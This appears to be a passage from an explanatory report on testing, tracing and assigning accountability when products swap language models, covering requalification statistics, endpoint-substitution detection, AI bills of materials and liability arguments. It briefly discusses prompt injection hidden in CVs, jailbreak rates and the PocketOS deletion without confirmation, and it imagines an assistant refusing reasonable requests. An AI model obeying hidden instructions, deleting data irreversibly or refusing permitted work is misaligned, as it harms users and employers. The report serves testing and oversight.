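The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for staff, sets out how an organisation can approve a downloaded model. The organisation records a named owner, the approved use, the exact version, a risk rating and a review date. Staff first run the model in an isolated environment without real data or credentials. They then test it on a fixed set of cases, including attacks and misuse, and save the prompts and results. The organisation doesn't approve the model if staff can't trace its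 origin and training data, if it did badly in realistic tests, or if the owner, version or review date is missing. Read strictly, the training-data condition would exclude many popular models, because their developers disclose only part of their training data.

The checklist is for models that an organisation runs itself. When a customer picks a model from a vendor's menu instead, the vendor has to carry out or share several of the steps.

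| Step | Model menu | Bring your own model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The vendor chooses the menu; the customer's administrator chooses what staff may use | The model's named owner at the customer |
| Requalification | The vendor, with its own prompt and tools; the customer, for its own use | The customer, ideally with the vendor's tests |
| Limited release | The vendor, to some customers; the administrator, to some staff | The customer |
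| Monitoring | The vendor and host, from logs; the customer, from results | The customer |
| Rollback | The vendor, while the old model is still on sale | The customer, while it keeps the old files |
| Incident notice | The vendor, to every customer using the model | The customer, to the vendor, which can warn others |
| Retirement | The developer sets the date and the vendor passes it on | The customer |

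A limited release can begin with a parallel run, in which the new model receives real requests but nobody acts on its answers. An employer could compare model B's rankings with model A's while recruiters see only A's. After that, a small group can start using the new model. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but the fault may still go unnoticed.

Oxford advises organisations to decide before launch who receives alerts and which thresholds trigger a review. The thresholds should cover falls as well as rises, since a drop in questions passed to staff can mean the new model is guessing more.

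Rollback, meaning a return to the previous set-up, requires the old model and the prompt and filters used with it. The vendor may have changed the prompt and filters for the new model, so it has to keep the old versions. Rollback doesn't undo what the new model did. An employer that went back from model B to model A would still have to find the applicants B had ranked and rank them again.

A useful incident notice would give the model version, the dates, the relevant settings and a test that reproduces the failure. If customers choose from the vendor's menu of models, the vendor can look up who used the faulty one. If they bring their own models, the vendor depends on a customer to report the problem and may then have to warn every customer. Few vendors' terms require the vendor or the customer to notify the other.

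### How many trials a new model needs

Requalification means retesting the product with a new model before allowing that model into use. Suppose the vendor of the applicant-ranking tool wants to know how often the tool obeys an instruction hidden in a CV. The vendor tests it with 300 different CVs, and the tool never obeys.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 trials without a failure the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 such CVs. The trials also have to be independent, so sending 30 CVs ten times each would provide much less evidence than sending 300 different ones.

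Finding out whether the new model is worse than the old one takes more trials. Suppose the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 3%. The number of trials needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 765 trials per model.

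A vendor that offers twelve models, each updated four times a year, would need about 36,700 trials a year to test for this one risk, assuming it can reuse the results for each outgoing version. At two minutes per result, checking them by hand would take more than 1,200 hours. The vendor would still miss one in five changes of this size. If none of the 48 updates made any difference, it could expect two or three false alarms.

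Some shortcuts reduce the number of trials, but each gives up some information.

| Shortcut | Trials per model | What the vendor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Test only whether the new model is worse | About 600 | Evidence that a model has improved |
| Look only for a rise from 1% to 5% | About 280 | A good chance of noticing smaller rises |
| Give both models the same inputs | About 390 at best | Nothing, but there is no saving if the models fail on different inputs |
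| Use hard inputs that make both models fail ten times as often | About 60 | The failure rate in ordinary use, and any new faults on easy inputs |

Testing with hard inputs saves the most and suits a quick check of each update. It works less well when a different company's model replaces the old one, because the vendor chose the inputs to expose the old model's weaknesses.

The vendor can also have another model grade the results, which reduces the labour but not the number of trials. The grader makes mistakes that could favour one of the models being compared, so a person should check a sample of its grades for each model. Offering fewer models reduces the number of trials by about 3,060 a year for each model removed. Customers have less choice as a result, but the models they can choose have been tested.

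### Pinned versions and logs

The simplest way to tell which model produced an output is to log the model at the time. A useful log entry includes the model's exact version, the host, the time, and the versions of the prompt, filters and tools. Oxford advises sending logs to a place the model can't access or change. It also warns against requesting a model by a label such as "latest" in production, because the model behind the label can change. Requesting a specific version instead is called pinning.

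A customer that downloads a model can compute a hash of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the customer has the right file. Customers of a hosted model can't do this and have to trust the identifier that the host reports.

Pinning a version on someone else's server doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer particular models) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. When they asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

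The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the host reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace did. But checking one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so a vendor could use it to decide when to run the expensive tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as similar methods. The paper demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

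In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built to keep a dated record of changes in an endpoint's behaviour. Every few hours it sends the endpoint 800 short requests and compares the answers with earlier ones. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A customer could use such a record to show when behaviour changed, but would still need the host to explain why.

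Asking a model to identify itself is no substitute for logging which model was used. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

### Comparing a model's answers with a known copy

If nobody kept a log, or the customer doesn't trust it, statistics can help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares a service with a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends both the same prompts, collects several answers from each and calculates

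D = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers, based on how many positions contain the same token. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a larger value, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester reports a difference.

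With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median statistical power of 77.4% to detect changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 endpoints differed statistically from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

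A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions to an endpoint and finds the known model with the most similar answers. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the best match was not the advertised model. For instance, the answers from what two of the services sold as GPT-5 were closer to those of a small open-weight model. These services bypass the developers' regional restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about companies that buy from a developer or an authorised cloud host.

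Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which offered Claude models. They asked obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers the same way each time, even if wrongly. They then checked whether the reseller's answers differed from the genuine model's more often than the genuine model's own answers vary. They describe a flag as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't reveal the cause.

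### False alarms and missed substitutions

In a product, these tests can easily flag an honest supplier as dishonest. Fang and colleagues ran genuine models with various system prompts, randomness settings and added documents, much as a vendor would. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 such set-ups, while their own method flagged none. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also warns that changed prompts and settings can cause false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on endpoints they had built themselves, its false-alarm rate was 4.67%, probably lower because their comparison didn't vary the settings in this way.

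A customer that wants to know whether its assistant runs on Claude can't tell by comparing the assistant's answers with those of Claude on its own, because the vendor's system prompt alone could make the two look like different models. Only the vendor, or someone else who has the prompt, can make a fair comparison.

Long conversations can also make tests reject a genuine model. Testers usually collect the trusted copy's answers in new conversations, but a model answers differently after several exchanges. Tian found that this difference led Model Equality Testing to reject the genuine model in 55 to 100% of repetitions across all nine models in the study. Another method, based on requests for random numbers, wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations.

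Tian's solution is to send the entire conversation to the official model several times and check whether the suspect reply stands out among the results. On two commercial models, this had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four replies. Each check costs about $0.45 for Sonnet, and the tester must use the same settings as the product. Tian also tried a reduced version of Fang and colleagues' method on long conversations with two models. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest sessions and caught 97% of substitutions, which supports some of their claims.

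Tests miss substitutions too. On Zhang and colleagues' own endpoints, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and Model Equality Testing missed 18.67%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling a quantized model from the original. Detection is also harder if the substitute answers only some requests. Fang and colleagues' method reached a 95% detection rate only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. A dishonest supplier that recognises a test can also try to evade it.

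A customer that checks only a model's identity can still accept a service that performs badly, even when the identification is correct. LLMmap identified the model at all three unofficial services as genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through each of them, compared with 83.82% through Google's official service.

Special hardware could provide stronger proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a server's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once, although the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The host has to offer this service, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For most companies with an official account, keeping good logs and occasionally rerunning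 their own tests is more practical.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies use a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to find which products contain a faulty part. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI version, in seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

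For each model, the list gives the name, identifier, version, date, producer and hash. It also describes known limitations and any earlier model the developer made it from. If the producer provides no version number, the author should record the version as unknown. This would help a buyer, because a model without a version is hard to pin. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act.

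A bill of materials would help a vendor find every product that includes a model found to be faulty. But it describes the whole system, so if a product routes requests among twelve models, the bill lists all twelve, and only the log can show which one ranked a particular applicant. A model the customer supplies won't be on the vendor's list, so the customer would have to add it and update the entry after each swap.

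### Model Maps

A bill of materials can list a model's immediate predecessor, but faults sometimes come from further back. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to document a model's whole ancestry. A model map is a diagram that links a family of models to the datasets, websites, benchmarks and other models that influenced it. Each link has one of 13 labels, such as fine-tuning, generating training data or filtering outputs.

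Hong and colleagues mapped 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 links, some nine steps from the finished model. Their paper cites Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 had accidentally trained on text that Claude 3 had made up, and repeated the same falsehoods. In another case, the developers of the open model OLMo 3 avoided building directly on Meta's Llama because of its licence, but some of OLMo 3's training data had been rewritten using Llama several steps back.

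A map of model lineage could show a customer whether a possible replacement shares an ancestor with their current model. If model A's bias came from a dataset that model B's developer also used, switching from A to B might not remove it. The map alone wouldn't prove that B has the same bias, because later training can weaken an inherited fault.

The maps leave out whatever developers don't disclose. The map for OLMo 3 has 681 items and the one for GPT-4 only 38, mostly because OpenAI published much less. The maps also omit indirect influences, such as experiments that led a developer to choose one dataset over another, and everything beyond the model, including the vendor's prompt, the customer's tools and the people affected. An employer that fine-tuned a model on its own hiring records would have to extend the map itself.

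*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It draws on public documents such as news articles and press releases, so private deals are missing. A customer could use the map to see that a vendor has announced a partnership with a host, but not what the host promised in the contract.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

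Some safeguards work whichever model is running. Under Oxford's checklist, staff should treat a model like an unknown program and restrict its access to files, networks, passwords and tools. These restrictions don't need retesting when the model changes, provided the system that holds the data enforces them.

The same applies to confirmation before an irreversible action, the step that was missing at PocketOS. If the model decides when to ask for permission, a new model may ask less often. The system that carries out the command, not the model, should therefore request confirmation and describe what the command will delete. Confirmation still depends on people, who may start approving requests without reading them if a new model triggers ten times as many. A delay before deletion works even if nobody was paying attention when the command was issued.

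Even if a filter works equally well on every model, the product's safety still depends on which model it uses. Suppose a filter blocked nine out of ten harmful answers from any model. Based on the US government's 2025 jailbreak tests, harmful answers would get through in about 10% of jailbreak attempts with DeepSeek's models and about 1% with the American models tested.

The filter may also catch a smaller share of one model's harmful answers than another's. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that output filters miss personal information and copyrighted text, and that some classify toxic language in a biased way. A vendor should therefore test its filter on answers from every model customers can choose. Testing with a safe model requires a large sample. If only 1% of its answers to the test prompts are harmful, the vendor needs about 30,000 answers to collect 300 harmful ones. The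 vendor could use harmful texts from another source, but these might not resemble what the new model would write. Many filters are also AI models themselves, so replacing the filter requires requalification too.

None of these limits can prevent a wrong decision that the product is allowed to make. A customer-service tool can misstate the refund policy without special permission, and an assistant can refuse reasonable requests without breaking an access rule. The applicant-ranking tool can discriminate using only its permission to return scores, and recruiters who confirm each shortlist may not notice.

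Monitoring the results can reveal such discrimination but takes time. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. To detect that gap with 80% power at the 5% level, the employer would need about 290 applicants of each sex, all ranked by the same version of the model. A small employer that changes models every few months might never have that many. A vendor could combine results from all customers using a menu model, but only one employer uses the fine-tuned model B. That employer would do better to test B before using it, with pairs of CVs that differ only in details that reveal the applicant's sex.

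## Arguments over who should be accountable

An employer that tested model B with paired CVs would probably discover that the model is biased against women, but very little currently requires anyone to run that test. Vendors' terms mostly leave testing to the customer, while EU law can treat the vendor as the provider of a tool that runs on a model the vendor has never seen. People who want a clearer rule disagree about whom to hold accountable. Some would choose the model developer, others the product vendor or the customer, and others would hold all three jointly accountable to the injured person.

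### What each company can see

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see who else contributes to a system. A company usually knows the firms it deals with and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both a model's training and its use to assess the risks reliably. They doubt that rules based on risk assessment suit such systems at all.

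That conclusion seems too strong for model swaps. An employer can measure whether a tool ranks women lower without knowing anything about the model's training. The horizon matters more when somebody has to explain the bias and remove it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that developers ask customers who they are and what they are building, as banks do, and that companies track how data flows between them. They acknowledge that these questions extend a developer's view by only a step or two.

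Even engineers who can see a possible harm may think dealing with it is somebody else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Software engineers divide large programs into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest, and the interviewees divided responsibility in much the same way. One had assembled translation software from existing parts as a demonstration. He didn't expect anyone to check its output for bias, and thought the client that deployed it was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from the customers.

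Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was describing how he understood his job, not making excuses. Another interviewee said he had no working hours for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. This suggests that giving engineers a specific duty, and time to do it, will achieve more than general appeals. Threats to a company's reputation also had an effect. One interviewee's employer cancelled a contract after news reports about what the customer was doing with the employer's software.

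The study is small, and the researchers found some participants through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. It also predates most products with interchangeable language models. But a replaceable model is a module, which makes it easy for the people on either side of it to treat its behaviour as someone else's responsibility.

### The model developer

Only the developer of a closed model can retrain it to guess less or to better resist hidden instructions. Vendors can add filters, but a fix by the developer reaches every product that uses the model.

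Hopkins and colleagues give a technical reason for starting with the developer when assigning accountability. They studied models that one organisation had trained to meet a particular definition of fairness and another had then fine-tuned. The second organisation could undo the first one's choice, but only by giving up something else it wanted from the model. A vendor or customer may therefore be unable to correct a developer's decision without a similar sacrifice.

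Another argument concerns fairness. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large AI companies typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, keep control of their models and disclaim liability for the results. Writing about a draft of the AI Act, they objected that a company using a model for a new purpose could be held responsible for training it had no access to, while the company that trained the model would have no obligations. The final Act gives model developers some duties, so this criticism is now weaker.

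Holding developers accountable is difficult because they don't know what people will do with their models. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a buyer uses to make gun barrels, and didn't see how he could prevent the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. And if developers were solely accountable, their customers might take less care. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, warns that companies might use AI recklessly because its provider had certified it.

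A narrower version of the position avoids most of these problems by holding the developer accountable only for its model's general faults and for describing them honestly, whichever product uses the model. For example, a developer can measure how often its model obeys hidden instructions without foreseeing that it will be used in a hiring tool. But this version would do little for the women whom model B ranked too low if the bias came from the employer's own hiring records.

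### The product vendor

The vendor made the model replaceable, built the rest of the product, and may advertise the choice of models as a reason to buy it. The people Widder and Nafus interviewed believed that engineers have more control over harm the closer they are to a specific use, and the vendor of a hiring tool is very close to one. Unlike the model's developer, the vendor can also decide which models the tool accepts.

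But a vendor can't test a model it never sees, and it may be a small company with less expertise than either the developer or the customer. Even a fixed menu of models creates a lot of work, since a vendor with 12 models and 200 customers has 2,400 combinations of model and customer, and prompt changes add more.

The vendor could reduce this work by testing the models on its menu on the product's standard tasks and, for customers' own models, locking the riskiest features until a model passes a set of tests. A customer that hosts the product itself could tamper with the lock, but it would have trouble claiming that it had relied on the vendor. The vendor would be accountable for the quality of the tests and the lock, and the customer for anything specific to its own use.

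### The customer

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators must hold the organisation that uses AI in a regulated activity primarily responsible. Their reason is that the organisation governs the setting in which the AI acts on its behalf, much as a bank does with its employees, though they don't claim it can control everything the AI does. Until better measures exist, they would judge an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

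A model swap strengthens the argument for holding the customer accountable, because the customer chose the new model, perhaps to save money, and knows what it will be used for.

The best objection, which Reed and colleagues raise in the same paper, is that present rules make users liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. Developers often keep a model's known faults confidential. A small employer could follow every instruction it received and still use a biased model.

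One argument for holding customers accountable is that they will then demand better information from suppliers. Reed and colleagues describe this happening in British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource computing to ensure that their suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. The think tank CERRE would also use existing contracts to impose duties.

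This works for banks because suppliers want their business. A small employer has much less bargaining power, and Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist such promises because agents are unpredictable. They would therefore also hold developers and vendors accountable, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, although it sells both models and AI products and so could be held accountable under this proposal.

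### Joint accountability

EU product liability law already lets some injured people claim full compensation from any liable company, though not for discrimination. Joint accountability would give the same right to a rejected applicant, who has no practical way to find out whether the model, the prompt or the fine-tuning lowered her score. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute that nobody stands out as responsible, has already led to arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

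Research on explanations supports the applicant's side. Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool in which one company's model processes an application and passes the result to another company's model. Each company can explain only its own step, by estimating how much a small change in the input would alter the output. The last company combines these estimates into an explanation for the applicant. Every estimate contains some error, and the later steps can magnify it. For a chain of d models, the paper proves a limit of this form:

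expected error at the end ≤ C^(d − 1) × expected error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d − 2))

The errors are squared distances from the correct explanation, and C and K depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C were 2, a chain of four models could multiply the first error by eight, before adding the errors from later steps. The error grows exponentially only if C is greater than 1.

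In simulations with small neural networks, the longer or wider the chain, the more the explanations passed along it differed from those computed with access to the whole system. They also consistently overstated how much a person would have to change to get a different decision. The data were artificial, and the method applies to numerical scores, not to reasons that a chatbot writes out. The problem would be small for a tool that uses one model, because its chain is short. It would be larger if one product extracted text from CVs, a second summarised it and a third ranked the summaries.

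If companies are jointly accountable, a careful one might pay for another's mistake because it is richer or easier to sue. Each company might also leave the testing to the others. Cobbe and colleagues raise a practical problem from data protection law, where joint controllers (organisations that together decide how to use personal data) must agree how to divide their duties. It is unclear how companies can do that if they don't know of each other, as may happen when a customer connects a downloaded model to a self-hosted product.

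Supporters can reply that the law can decide separately whom the applicant may claim from and who finally pays. It could let her claim from any company that shaped the outcome, then divide the cost among those companies by contribution, using logs and test results. It could leave out companies that only supplied supporting services, since Cobbe and colleagues do not consider every participant responsible for the result. If one company is bankrupt or can't be found, the others would have to cover its share. That is unfair to them, but otherwise the loss would fall on the applicant, who gained nothing from the tool.

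### Four tests for dividing the duties

Teichmann proposes dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Companies should answer for what they control and for harms they can reasonably foresee. Those that profit should bear a share of the burden in proportion to their profit, and each task should go to someone with the skill, resources and access to do it. The table applies these tests to the applicant-ranking tool after the employer has installed its fine-tuned model B.

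| Test | Original developer of B | Vendor of the tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The original training | The prompt, the tools and which models the tool accepts | The fine-tuning, the choice of B and the recruiters' checks |
| Foreseeability | That language models can be biased | That a hiring tool can discriminate | That past hiring records may reflect bias |
| Benefit | Little or none if the weights are free | Income from the tool | Cheaper recruitment |
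| Capability | Can retrain its own model but not the employer's copy | Has the bias tests | Has B and the applications, but perhaps no specialists |

Most of the duty falls on the employer and the vendor. Both gain from the tool, so the benefit test does little to separate them. The employer controls B but may not know how to test it, so the control and capability tests conflict. Teichmann believes that applying all four tests together leaves no company with a task it can't perform. But the article doesn't rank the tests, and in this case a duty based on control alone could give the employer such a task.

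### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists who study law often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Accidents and precautions both use up resources, so if someone else had the duty, society would pay more for the same protection or get less protection for the same money.

Suppose that testing one model properly in the ranking tool costs $40,000. If the vendor tests a menu model that 200 customers use, the cost is $200 per customer. If all 200 ran the test themselves, they would spend $8 million in total. The owner of a private model used by only one customer would pay the full $40,000.

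Whether the test is worth its price depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose it reduces the chance of a $500,000 loss from discrimination from 3% to 1%, which cuts expected losses by $10,000 per customer. Testing the menu model would cost the vendor $40,000 and prevent $2 million in expected losses, while testing the private model would cost four times what it saves. On these invented figures, a strict comparison of costs and benefits would justify letting the employer use its private model untested.

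A cheaper arrangement is possible if most of the money goes into designing the test. Suppose designing it costs $35,000 and running it costs $5,000. A vendor that has already designed the test for its menu could give it to the employer, who would spend $5,000 to save $10,000. For private models, it may therefore be cheapest for the vendor to supply the test and the customer to run it.

The calculation works only if the $500,000 includes the applicants' losses. An employer that expects few applicants to sue will count less than the full amount and test too little, so it needs a legal reason to count their losses. Which company can prevent a harm most cheaply also depends on the harm. The developer can probably do so when a model obeys hidden instructions, while in the PocketOS case the infrastructure company could have prevented the loss by delaying the deletion. Because of the accountability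 horizon, a company may not know that it is best placed to act.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule aimed at one company can fail because another company responds by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this possibility as a game between a company that develops general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it. In a model-agnostic product, these would be the model developer and the vendor. The game has four steps:

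1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the vendor or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level b₀.
4. The vendor raises it to the final level b₁.

Either company can drop out, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, their profits are

developer: s × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

vendor: (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

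where s is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, the last improvements are the most expensive.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the vendor adds another 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

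Now the regulator requires the vendor, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already at 0.5, but the developer can now stop investing in safety because the vendor has to reach 0.49 anyway. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the vendor does all the safety work and earns about 0.005, just enough to stay in the market. In the paper's own version, the companies also renegotiate their shares. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49.

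A minimum safety standard for the vendor backfires when it is lower than the safety the product would reach without it, and the developer earns more by letting the vendor just meet the standard than by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, such a standard always exists if both companies receive some of the revenue.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. At 0.38, safety would fall by almost a quarter. Lower minimums change nothing, while higher ones improve safety. A minimum of 1 for the vendor alone would double safety to 1 but leave the vendor with no profit. The result is therefore an argument only against weak rules for vendors.

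Regulating both companies can leave them both better off. With minimum safety levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the vendor, the product reaches a safety level of 1 and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a promise instead, because the vendor moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In their simulations of 49,686 games where companies invest in performance as well as safety, rules also backfired when they were slightly too weak and applied mainly to the vendor.

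These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure, safer products earn more, and nobody breaks the rules. They also assume that the vendor can make the model it receives safer but not less safe. In practice, a vendor or customer can make a product less safe by fine-tuning or replacing the model.

The game also has only one developer. If vendors can easily switch models, a developer that neglects safety may lose them to a competitor, which would make backfiring less likely. A developer that gives its weights away receives no share of the revenue, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The game is a good reason to ask how developers would respond to a rule for vendors, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular rule would reduce safety.

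### Effects on choice and competition

If developers were accountable for every product built on their models, they would want to know what those products were. They might sell only to approved vendors and refuse risky uses such as toys, which would leave customers with fewer models to choose from. Publishing weights would become riskier for developers, because they can't withdraw a published model after a fault is found. Large developers could afford lawyers and insurance more easily than new ones. On the other hand, developers would have more reason to make their models safer than they do when customers bear the losses, because a safer model would give them lower costs than their competitors.

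If vendors were accountable for model behaviour, they would probably offer fewer models, because they would have to test each one. A $40,000 test costs $200 per customer for a model with 200 customers but $10,000 for one with four. This could keep new developers out, since customers couldn't use a model until it had been tested and vendors wouldn't test one that had no users. A new developer could pay for the test, as long as the vendor or an independent tester ran it and reported the result.

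Making customers accountable gives vendors the most freedom to offer choice, since they risk little by accepting almost any model. But this may create little actual competition. A customer that bears the risk has good reason to choose a well-known model and keep it, and nearly all leading agents already rely on three model families. Cobbe and colleagues add that technical obstacles, cost and bundled services can make components harder to swap. Large organisations with their own testers would benefit most from the wider choice.

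Joint accountability would give companies a reason to avoid partners they don't know. A company that owns the model, the cloud service and the application has fewer partners, so the rule could favour Microsoft and Google over smaller firms. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues were already describing a market consolidating around those two companies and Amazon. Lawmakers could protect small suppliers by capping what each has to pay, but an injured person might then receive less than her full loss if the other companies couldn't pay the rest.
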